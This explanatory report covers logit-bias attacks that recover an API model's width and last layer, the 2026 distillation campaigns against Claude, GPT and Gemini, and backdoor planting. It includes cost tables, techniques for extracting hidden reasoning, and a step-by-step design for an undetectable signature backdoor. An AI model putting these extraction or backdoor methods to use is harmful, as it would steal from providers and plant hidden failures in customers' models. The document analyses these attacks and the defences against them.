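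If the attacker adds a bias B of 20 to token i's score and the API returns −2 for token i and −12 for the reference token R, then token i's original score was 10 below R's. Each query reveals the scores of four tokens relative to R, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. The attacker repeats this for more than d prompts, where d is the model's width. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, because the scores of slightly more than d tokens per prompt are enough.

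With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models available in January 2024. They measured the width of all five, and OpenAI confirmed the figures. They recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage, two small older models, and estimated the cost of recovering it for the other three.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
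| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

After the researchers corrected for the unknown G, the recovered weights for ada and babbage differed from the real ones by less than 0.0007 on average. In their tests on open models, random weights differed from the real ones by about 0.02. They could also tell from the log-probabilities which of two common normalisation methods the models used, a design detail OpenAI could otherwise have kept secret.

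Finlayson and colleagues tried to find the width of gpt-3.5-turbo without OpenAI's help. They collected nearly 6,000 score lists in February 2024, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make a model look wider. A width of 4,096 would suggest that the model uses about 7 billion weights for each token. The guess is sensible, but their measurement alone doesn't establish it, and the width OpenAI confirmed to Carlini's team remains unpublished.

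### How far this is from a whole model

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the largest LLaMA model, it holds 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 262 million of 65 billion, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered and no obvious way to recover the one before it.

Researchers had already extracted some small neural networks almost exactly. Those attacks rely on the ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network made of ReLUs behaves like many flat surfaces joined at creases, and an attacker can find the creases by changing the input by tiny amounts. Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why this fails on production language models. These models take text as whole tokens, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to the input. They also use other types of unit and extra components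 that the attacks can't handle, are vastly larger, and produce outputs with limited precision.

The price of queries would not offer much protection if someone found a way to recover all of a model's weights. Suppose a model has 65 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about a trillion bits. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so the attacker would need at least 63 billion output tokens. At an assumed half a cent per thousand tokens, the output would cost around $300,000. A real attack would surely need far more, but this minimum is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The rest of the model stays secret because nobody knows how to turn its answers into equations that a computer can solve.

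Providers often quantise weights to 4 or 8 bits, and Carlini and colleagues suggest that this might one day help an attacker find the exact W. Of all the matrices WG that fit the outputs, only one should consist entirely of values that quantisation permits. This kind of search is extremely hard in general, although particular cases may be easier.

The later theoretical paper *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies whether an efficient algorithm can steal hidden Markov models, an early and much simpler kind of language model, and a broader family related to them. Even a full solution for that family would not cover a transformer's nonlinear layers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, conclude that current theory cannot determine how much of a model an attacker could extract under given limits. *What do your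 logits know?* (2026) describes a different kind of leak, which threatens privacy but does not help an attacker recover the weights. It shows that a model's few highest scores can reveal details of an input that the user did not ask about. Simple classifiers predicted many of these details better than chance, using only as much information as a standard API returns.

No published attack appears to recover a whole frontier model, or even two consecutive layers of one. Before 2024, few people expected anyone to extract even one layer, so a breakthrough is possible. For now, a competitor who wants a working copy has better options, such as bribing an employee or training on the model's answers.

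### What the defences cost honest customers

Before Carlini and colleagues published their attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The paper gives few details. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI had restricted log-probabilities and was relying on the attack being slow without them. OpenAI had already blocked a cheaper method in 2023 by no longer letting customers request log-probabilities for every token of their own prompt.

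Hiding log-probabilities while keeping logit bias slows an attacker but doesn't stop them. The attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed reveals the score. Carlini and colleagues got this down to 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when they could see five log-probabilities. Only one attacker may have to make the extra queries. Finlayson and colleagues note that someone who has mapped the space containing a model's score lists can publish the map, and others can then fill in a complete list from about d of its scores. Hiding log-probabilities also prevents honest customers from seeing how confident the model was.

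Removing logit bias works better, and in 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full score lists without it. But the hospital could then no longer steer its assistant towards the five triage categories. Replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some control and still stop the attack. Another compromise is to let customers use logit bias or see log-probabilities, but never both in one request. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this makes the attack about ten times as expensive, which is a weak deterrent because the attack otherwise costs as little as $12.

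Rounding does little to protect small models. If the service in the worked example gives only two decimals, the attacker recovers w = (1.95, −0.98) and b = 0.49, close enough for most purposes. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals did not affect their equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three weakened the attacks, but they still far outperformed attacks that used only the predicted class. Rounding protected some decision trees better, because it made more leaves return the same output. Customers who only need to know whether a probability is above 50% would hardly notice the rounding, but a bank that ranks thousands of similar loan applicants might.

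Carlini and colleagues found that quantising a LLaMA model did not disrupt their attack, which recovered the model's width as easily with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit ones. Adding enough random noise to the scores can disrupt the attack, but it makes the scores less useful to everyone. The noise also has to stay the same whenever a customer repeats a prompt, or an attacker could average it away. Another defence adds fake dimensions to the last layer, with too little influence to change the predictions noticeably. Carlini's team used it to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide. This defence does little beyond hiding the width.

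Query limits are useless against a model that 41 queries can expose, because a limit that low would also drive away customers. They make more sense for language models, where an attacker needs at least d scores for each prompt. A provider could cap biased queries at about a fifth of d per prompt, but attackers can open many accounts. To enforce the cap across accounts, the provider would have to pool records of everyone's prompts, which creates a new privacy risk for innocent customers.

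Detection has the same drawback, since the provider must examine its customers' traffic. The language-model attack should be easy to notice because it sends the same prompt thousands of times under different biases, but a determined attacker can spread the queries out and mix them with ordinary ones. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, reviewed more than 100 papers on model stealing and found that attackers can fool many of the defences, while others work only under specific conditions. They add that detection alone doesn't protect a model, because the owner learns only that someone is trying to steal it or already has. Evidence from real services is also scarce. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on production systems less than half as often as they test attacks.

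Finlayson and colleagues favor leaving the interface open. The space that contains a model's score lists identifies the model, and it changes when the provider retrains the last layer. If the scores change but the space stays the same, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Customers could use this to detect unannounced updates, but not if the provider blocks access to the scores. For a large language model, where the known attack recovers only one layer of little practical use, this check may be worth more to customers than secrecy is to the provider. A provider that sells predictions from a small model has much more to lose, because the same access can let an attacker copy the entire model for a few cents.

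## The distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT and Gemini

A company that can't calculate a large model's weights can still train its own model on the large model's answers. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which make GPT, Gemini and Claude, accused competitors of distilling these models without permission and on a huge scale. The companies that they and the US government have named are all Chinese.

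### How distillation works

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The student's developer collects a large number of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The training is the usual next-token training, with the teacher's text as the label. For each token y_t in the teacher's answer to a prompt x, the student's error is

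−log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here q is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The error is 1.6 if q is 20% and 0.1 if q is 90%. As training reduces the total error, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

A developer that distils its own model can train the student to match the teacher's full list of probabilities or its internal activations as well as its text, while an outsider usually gets only the text. Otherwise the methods are much the same, and *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that each technique used in "adversarial" distillation also has harmless uses. The difference is whether the distillation is permitted, which a provider can't tell from a prompt.

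Outsiders particularly want the reasoning that recent models write out before they answer. Suppose the teacher solves a competition problem whose answer is 204. The student can learn very little from the number and might just memorise it. But the teacher's working could run to 3,000 tokens and show which approach it tried, where it found a mistake and how it checked the result. The student learns to predict all of these tokens, and the same methods help with other problems.

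The teacher's grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which the student writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A program can grade arithmetic or test computer code, but it can't reliably grade a legal summary or a triage note. Human graders are slow and expensive, so using a strong model to grade against a written list of criteria saves a lot of money. Because the grades are for the student's own answers, they also help correct the student's own mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an outsider can ask the teacher to explain its grading, then use its criteria and its way of finding errors as further training data.

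### Who has accused whom

In February 2026 OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge, according to The Decoder.

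Anthropic published a more detailed account on 23 February, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1%, but it made valuable kinds of requests, having Claude grade answers and write out reasoning step by step. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

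Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so these companies allegedly went through proxy services, known as transfer stations, that resell access. The proxies open accounts in bulk, spread requests across them and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a market around these services, with suppliers of foreign phone numbers, false identity documents and ways to pay in local currency. Students, professors and software developers also buy access. Some resellers cheat their customers, and some sell records of customers' conversations to companies that train models, so a company can distil Claude without sending it any requests.

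In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that foreign companies were using such campaigns to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

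Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, followed on 8 September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about this, and they call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

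The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave a much higher figure for Alibaba, of over 151 million exchanges between May and July. That period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two figures can't be added together. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models', and kept exchanges for training.

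OpenAI made its latest accusation on 30 September. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, operators manipulated its models into revealing reasoning that the company keeps encrypted. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but was not sure that all the operators belonged to the same group.

| Accuser and date | Accused | Alleged scale |
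|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Not named | Over 100,000 requests in one campaign |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Six companies | Billions of tokens since at least late 2024 |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July |
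| | Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July |
| | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| | Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot, for part of the activity | 16,000 requests from about 4,000 users, 24 and 25 July |

### What a campaign costs

None of the accusers has published what the accused companies paid, but the cost can be roughly estimated. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output, at $20 per million tokens, the campaign would have bought 26 billion tokens for $520,000. Uren reports that grey-market prices run as much as 70% to 90% below the official ones, which would reduce the cost to between $52,000 and $156,000.

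This figure leaves out the input, which can be long in coding work because the software keeps resending earlier parts of the session. At an assumed 10,000 input tokens per exchange and $4 per million, the input would double the official price to about $1 million. The output alone for Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would cost about $6 million. The distiller also has to pay engineers and buy computing time to train the student. Still, distillation doesn't require bribing an employee, and these sums are small beside the nearly $200 million that Google reportedly spent to train Gemini Ultra.

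DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. At the prices estimated above, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost about $6,000, and a hundred times as many would have cost only about $600,000. If the agencies are right about the distillation, the $5.6 million figure mainly omits what American companies spent on building the models that DeepSeek distilled.

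### How far the evidence goes

Most of the evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, data attached to requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it traced the request data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it has not published that data. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI also gave no technical evidence for linking Moonshot to the July activity and declined to share more "for security reasons". The secrecy is understandable because publishing the signals would help future distillers avoid detection, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the attribution.

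Shared proxies make it even harder to attribute traffic to individual companies. When Anthropic banned the first group of accounts it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second group, and some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An internet address might identify the proxy service but not its customer. The totals are probably more reliable than the breakdown by company, although they also depend on Anthropic's judgement of which requests were distillation.

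There is some independent evidence that outsiders could extract hidden reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes tests in which security researchers did so with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The tests don't show whether anyone else had done so, and OpenAI said that the July attempts were not necessarily successful.

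The agencies' advisory should carry extra weight because it comes from outside the industry, but its dates have a serious problem. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models are too recent to have helped train the original versions. Those eight are Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), two Gemini 2.5 models (that spring), Claude Sonnet 4 (May), Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the end of September).

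DeepSeek released updated versions of both models later in 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. Even then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit a period that ended in mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and use, so training on its outputs would hardly be theft. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September account of distillation describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu. The agencies may have information that Anthropic chose not to publish, but their advisory is still an unreliable source on which models were trained on which others' outputs.

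Anthropic also has a political interest in the campaigns, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China. It argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for these restrictions, since large-scale distillation needs advanced chips and makes Chinese laboratories look more innovative than they are. This interest does not discredit Anthropic's figures, but it is a reason to have them independently audited.

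#### What the accused say

In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations. The Chinese embassy called the White House's April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

Critics also point out that the companies now complaining built their own models on other people's work. The Decoder noted the irony when it reported Google's and OpenAI's complaints about data theft. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This weakens any argument that learning from someone else's text is wrong in itself. Someone could reasonably think that training on Claude's answers should be legal, but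 that wouldn't excuse using stolen credit cards and other people's API keys, which Anthropic says the proxy services rely on.

### How much a student really learns

Early research suggested that distillation posed little threat to providers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the copies nearly as good as ChatGPT. Closer testing showed that the copies had learned ChatGPT's confident style but improved little or not at all on tasks that the training data did not cover well. The researchers concluded that developers would do better to improve the underlying model than to imitate a proprietary one.

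Underlying models have since improved greatly, and teachers now produce long reasoning. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Gemini model. Its score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%. DeepSeek made a more direct comparison in its 2025 paper on R1. A 32-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning scored 47% on the same competition, while another trained on R1's answers scored 73%. The test is small, and both studies concern mathematics, where answers are easy to check. But they suggest that a capable student can learn quickly from good reasoning, and that the 2023 result is no longer strong evidence.

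The number of exchanges in a distillation campaign is a poor measure of its benefit. At 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion on which it pre-trained V3. Such a small share could still matter, since training on only 1,000 examples nearly doubled a score in the s1 experiment. The benefit depends on what the student model has already learned and on what the exchanges contain.

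Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that a laboratory with no training process of its own for a skill can gain a lot by distilling the best model in that area, but much less elsewhere. It describes most distillation as fairly mundane work in which a model cleans and refines data the laboratory already has. Many models could do that work, though one is usually best at it. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* notes that some experts doubt whether distillation alone can explain how fast Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek have improved.

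Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. It says it also found that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that barely mention those subjects, because general reasoning helps with everything. The report gives no data for either claim. The claim that distillation can speed up a capable laboratory seems well supported. Testing the agencies' stronger claim, that it is the core of Chinese AI development, would require comparing a model trained with the distilled data to the same model trained without it, which only the accused companies could do.

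### Defences and their cost to honest customers

Providers' main defence is to look for patterns in traffic. A single request for a careful data analysis with complete reasoning is harmless, but Anthropic says such a request becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

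Checks like these work better against some campaigns than others. At the alleged peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, about 860 each. In OpenAI's July case, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests, an average of four each. A limit on requests per account could stop the first campaign but would miss the second. The provider has to compare the contents of many customers' requests to find it.

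Identity checks make new accounts more expensive. Anthropic can now require suspicious customers to prove who they are, and bans those who fail. But grey-market suppliers forge documents, and Uren reports that some travel to low-income countries to recruit people who will complete the checks in person. An attacker with a stolen API key can skip the check, because the key's owner has already passed it. Some methods of identifying customers also cause resentment. Xataka reports that in March Anthropic quietly began looking for signs such as Chinese time zones and links to Chinese AI companies, and stopped after a researcher discovered the practice.

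#### Hiding the reasoning

Distillers want a model's reasoning most, so providers now withhold it and show customers a summary. The summaries are worse training material, but they also give honest customers less information. If the hospital's triage assistant rates a patient with chest pain as low priority, the staff might want to read the model's full reasoning, but they can't.

Hidden reasoning is also hard to protect from someone who can try thousands of times. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting it. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. A distiller needs only one working technique, and a filter that stops 99.9% of them would still let about 12 through in a test of that size.

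#### Marking the answers

A provider can also watermark its model's text so that it can later recognise a student trained on that text. The provider uses a secret rule to make some tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a statistical test can find it in a long enough sample. Students can absorb features of generated text that readers don't see, including watermarks. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues could detect a student's training on watermarked text even when that text made up only 5% of the training data.

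A fingerprint works similarly. The provider gives unusual answers to a few rare prompts and later tries those prompts on the suspected student model. Neither method stops the copying, and a careful distiller can have another model rewrite the answers before training on them. Innocent developers could also be accused, because people post Claude's and ChatGPT's answers all over the web, and anyone who collects web pages for training will pick some of them up. A faint mark therefore doesn't prove a campaign, but a strong one would at least give outsiders something to test, which the current accusations mostly lack.

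#### Giving suspects worse answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. This makes the stolen data less useful without alerting the distiller. But an honest customer who is wrongly suspected won't know that the responses have been altered either. A researcher could publish a false measurement of the model, or a hospital could get bad triage advice, which is much more serious than getting an error message.

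In June, Anthropic apologised for secretly degrading Claude Fable 5's answers when it suspected distillation, and promised to switch such requests openly to an older model instead, according to goargulaainews (2026), an aggregator and so a weak source. If that report is right, in September the agencies recommended much the same practice that Anthropic had abandoned three months earlier. The open switch is better for customers, but it also lets distillers see which requests to change, which is presumably why Anthropic first chose secrecy.

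#### Anthropic's October figures

On 12 October Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes the changes that led to the drop. API accounts created since 31 August can't edit certain earlier parts of a conversation when they use the newest models. Older models, which have weaker protections, can't read the newer models' reasoning. Two classifiers look for attempts to extract reasoning, and Anthropic says that it sometimes bans the accounts in a campaign within two hours of its start.

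Honest developers also edit earlier parts of conversations, for instance to shorten them, and some had to rewrite their software. Anthropic offers them a stopgap that drops the affected reasoning, but warns that it can greatly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, even when the customer gets no answer. This makes it expensive to try 12,000 techniques. Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%. If that applies to individual requests, an honest business that sends a million requests could have up to 1,000 blocked, and might have to pay for them.

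Anthropic has also given up revenue, which shows that it takes the threat seriously. It says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. At $20 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $20 million, although much of the traffic was probably input tokens, which are cheaper.

The fall of 90% to 99% is Anthropic's own measurement, and it covers only the extraction that Anthropic can detect on its own platform. The measured amount would fall whether distillers stopped, found a method Anthropic doesn't recognise, or moved to another provider. Zhipu reportedly gave up on Fable's cyber abilities and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Clubic notes that Anthropic doesn't know how long the new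 measures will work.

### Washington's options

The American government has so far done more to publicise distillation than to punish it. According to ASIS International, the White House promised in the April memo to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Lawfare doubted that any of this would worry Chinese laboratories. In the September advisory, the government asks American companies to detect campaigns, alter their responses and exchange intelligence.

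Exchanging intelligence is probably the most useful of the three, because proxy networks spread their requests over several providers and cloud platforms, and each company sees only its own share. More companies would also learn about the same customers. Export controls are a stronger tool, which the government briefly applied to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models before lifting them at the end of June. Uren thinks the controls would have prevented distillation, but only because they effectively kept everyone from using the models.

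Anthropic wants penalties aimed at particular companies, and points out that Alibaba has American investors and business operations in the United States. In June the Commerce Department was preparing to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Uren wrote in early July that the administration had held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy American technology openly, but would do much less to keep it from using Claude, which Anthropic already refuses to sell in China.

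## BadNets and the backdoors a hired trainer can plant

The provider was the victim in the thefts, extraction attacks and distillation campaigns described so far. A customer who pays someone else to train a model also takes a risk, because the trainer can plant a backdoor that makes the model fail when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or a mark in a picture. The model works well on inputs without the trigger, so the customer can test it and start using it without discovering the backdoor.

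*You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network, in 2013. In the best-known early study, *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted backdoors in networks that read handwritten digits and road signs.

### Two customers at risk

One customer in *BadNets* outsources the training. This customer designs the network, choosing the number and size of its layers, and sends the design to a trainer, who returns the weights. The customer has kept some labelled examples back and accepts the model only if

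A(F, D_valid) ≥ a*

Here A is the accuracy of the model F on the held-back examples D_valid, and a* is the target accuracy. The trainer never sees those examples and can't change the network's design, but can do anything else, such as adding training examples, changing labels, adjusting the training settings or setting weights by hand. An outsider who can only poison the training data can also plant a backdoor, but has much less freedom.

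The other customer downloads a finished model from a public repository and adapts it to a related task by retraining its last few layers. This case is harder for the attacker because the customer's training comes after the attacker's and might erase the backdoor.

The attack takes little money or effort from a hired trainer, because the customer already pays for the computing time and the trainer only has to add some doctored training examples. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of the image. The backdoored networks misread more than 99% of the marked digits as the attacker intended. When the attack targeted one digit at a time, their error rate on unmarked digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above an honestly trained network's.

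### The sticker on the stop sign

Gu and colleagues then attacked a network that finds and classifies road signs in photographs taken from a car. They used a public dataset of 8,612 American images with three classes of sign: stop, speed limit and warning. On some of the stop signs, they pasted a picture about as large as a Post-it note would be on a real sign. They relabelled those signs as speed limits and trained the network on the altered data. They made three versions, each with a different trigger, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower.

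| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Marked stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The network with the flower backdoor classified clean signs slightly more accurately than the network without a backdoor. To test the attack on a physical sign, the researchers only had to stick a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photograph it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. They tested only one sign, which is little evidence of how reliably the attack works outdoors.

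For the second customer, BadNets took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean photographs of five classes of Swedish signs. It left the earlier layers, which pick out shapes and colours, unchanged.

| Starting point for the Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
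| Backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored network, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored network, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived because certain neurons in the earlier layers responded only to the sticker, and the customer's retraining didn't change them. To strengthen the backdoor, the researchers multiplied the weights leading into those neurons before publishing the American network. The 25% drop in accuracy that the paper highlights comes from multiplying the weights by 20. That version scored 45.1% on marked signs, compared with 70.2% for the network without the backdoor.

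Without strengthening, the sticker reduced accuracy by about 13 percentage points. The Swedish experiment measured only lost accuracy, not whether an attacker could still make the network mistake one chosen sign for another, as the hired trainer could in the American experiment.

### Why a clean test set can't reveal it

A customer who tests a model measures an average:

measured accuracy = (1 − r)·a + r·b

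Here r is the share of test images that contain the trigger, a is the accuracy on clean images, and b is the accuracy on triggered images. The customer's test images have no stickers, so r is zero and b does not affect the measured accuracy. Even if one image in a thousand contained the trigger, the measured accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

A more careful customer could check accuracy on each class separately. The bomb backdoor reduced accuracy on speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, a much larger drop than the average suggests. But the customer has no honestly trained network for comparison and would probably blame the training data. Likewise, a customer whose Swedish network scores 68.3% cannot know that an honestly trained one would have scored 72.7%.

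Testing with stickers helps only if the customer guesses the right sticker. In the hospital's triage assistant, the trigger could be a street name, a spelling mistake or a phrase that appears in none of the old notes. To rule out a backdoor, the hospital would have to try every trigger the trainer might have chosen.

Customers who download a model can at least check its hash to confirm that they received the file the publisher uploaded. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Gu and colleagues found that 22 of the 39 models listed in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pretrained models, had no hash. Another model's hash didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The researchers recommended that repositories require digital signatures, which prove who published a file but don't protect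 customers if the publisher planted the backdoor.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

The road-sign networks contained neurons that fired only when the sticker was present, so a customer with the weights might find the backdoor by examining them. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors can't be found by any feasible examination. In their example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loans. Snoogle then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, telling them which insignificant digits of their application to change so that the model always approves it.

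The simplest version works like a combination lock. The trainer divides the numbers in the input into n groups and chooses a secret bit, 0 or 1, for each. A group passes if its count of non-negative values is odd when its bit is 1, or even when its bit is 0. If every group passes, the network gives whatever answer the trainer has encoded in one particular input value. Otherwise it behaves normally.

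A given input passes with probability 2^−n, about one in a million for n = 20, so ordinary testing won't find the combination by chance. The trainer can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group. But anyone who examines the network can read the combination, and someone who collects enough altered inputs can work it out.

#### The version with digital signatures

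A digital signature scheme has two keys. The owner of the private signing key can sign messages. Anyone with the public verification key can check a signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the signing key. The trainer uses such a scheme as follows:

1. The trainer trains an honest classifier h and generates a pair of keys.
2. The trainer adds a signature checker, which contains the verification key and can itself be a small neural network.
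3. The combined network reads every input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the desired answer, and a string of bits σ where a signature could be.
4. If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the network gives the answer y. Otherwise it gives h's usual answer.
5. To get a loan approved, the trainer sets y to "approve", signs w and y with the signing key, and writes the signature into σ.

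This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, where n is now the length of the signature. A loan form may be too short to hide a signature, but a photograph has plenty of room. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. The trainer would have to change only the last bit of at most 0.34% of them.

#### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define the term by comparison with honest training. An inspector receives either an honestly trained model h or a backdoored model h̃, and runs a program A to tell which it is. With query access, the backdoor is undetectable if every efficient program A satisfies

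|Pr[A outputs 1 when it queries h] − Pr[A outputs 1 when it queries h̃]| ≤ n^−ω(1)

The right-hand side shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n grows. This parameter can be thought of as the length of the key. The inspector can therefore do practically no better than guess.

The signature backdoor meets this condition for any classifier. The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so an inspector would have to forge a signature to find a difference. Someone with the weights might recognise the signature checker and conclude that the model has a backdoor, but they still couldn't create an input that activates it, even after seeing other people's signed inputs.

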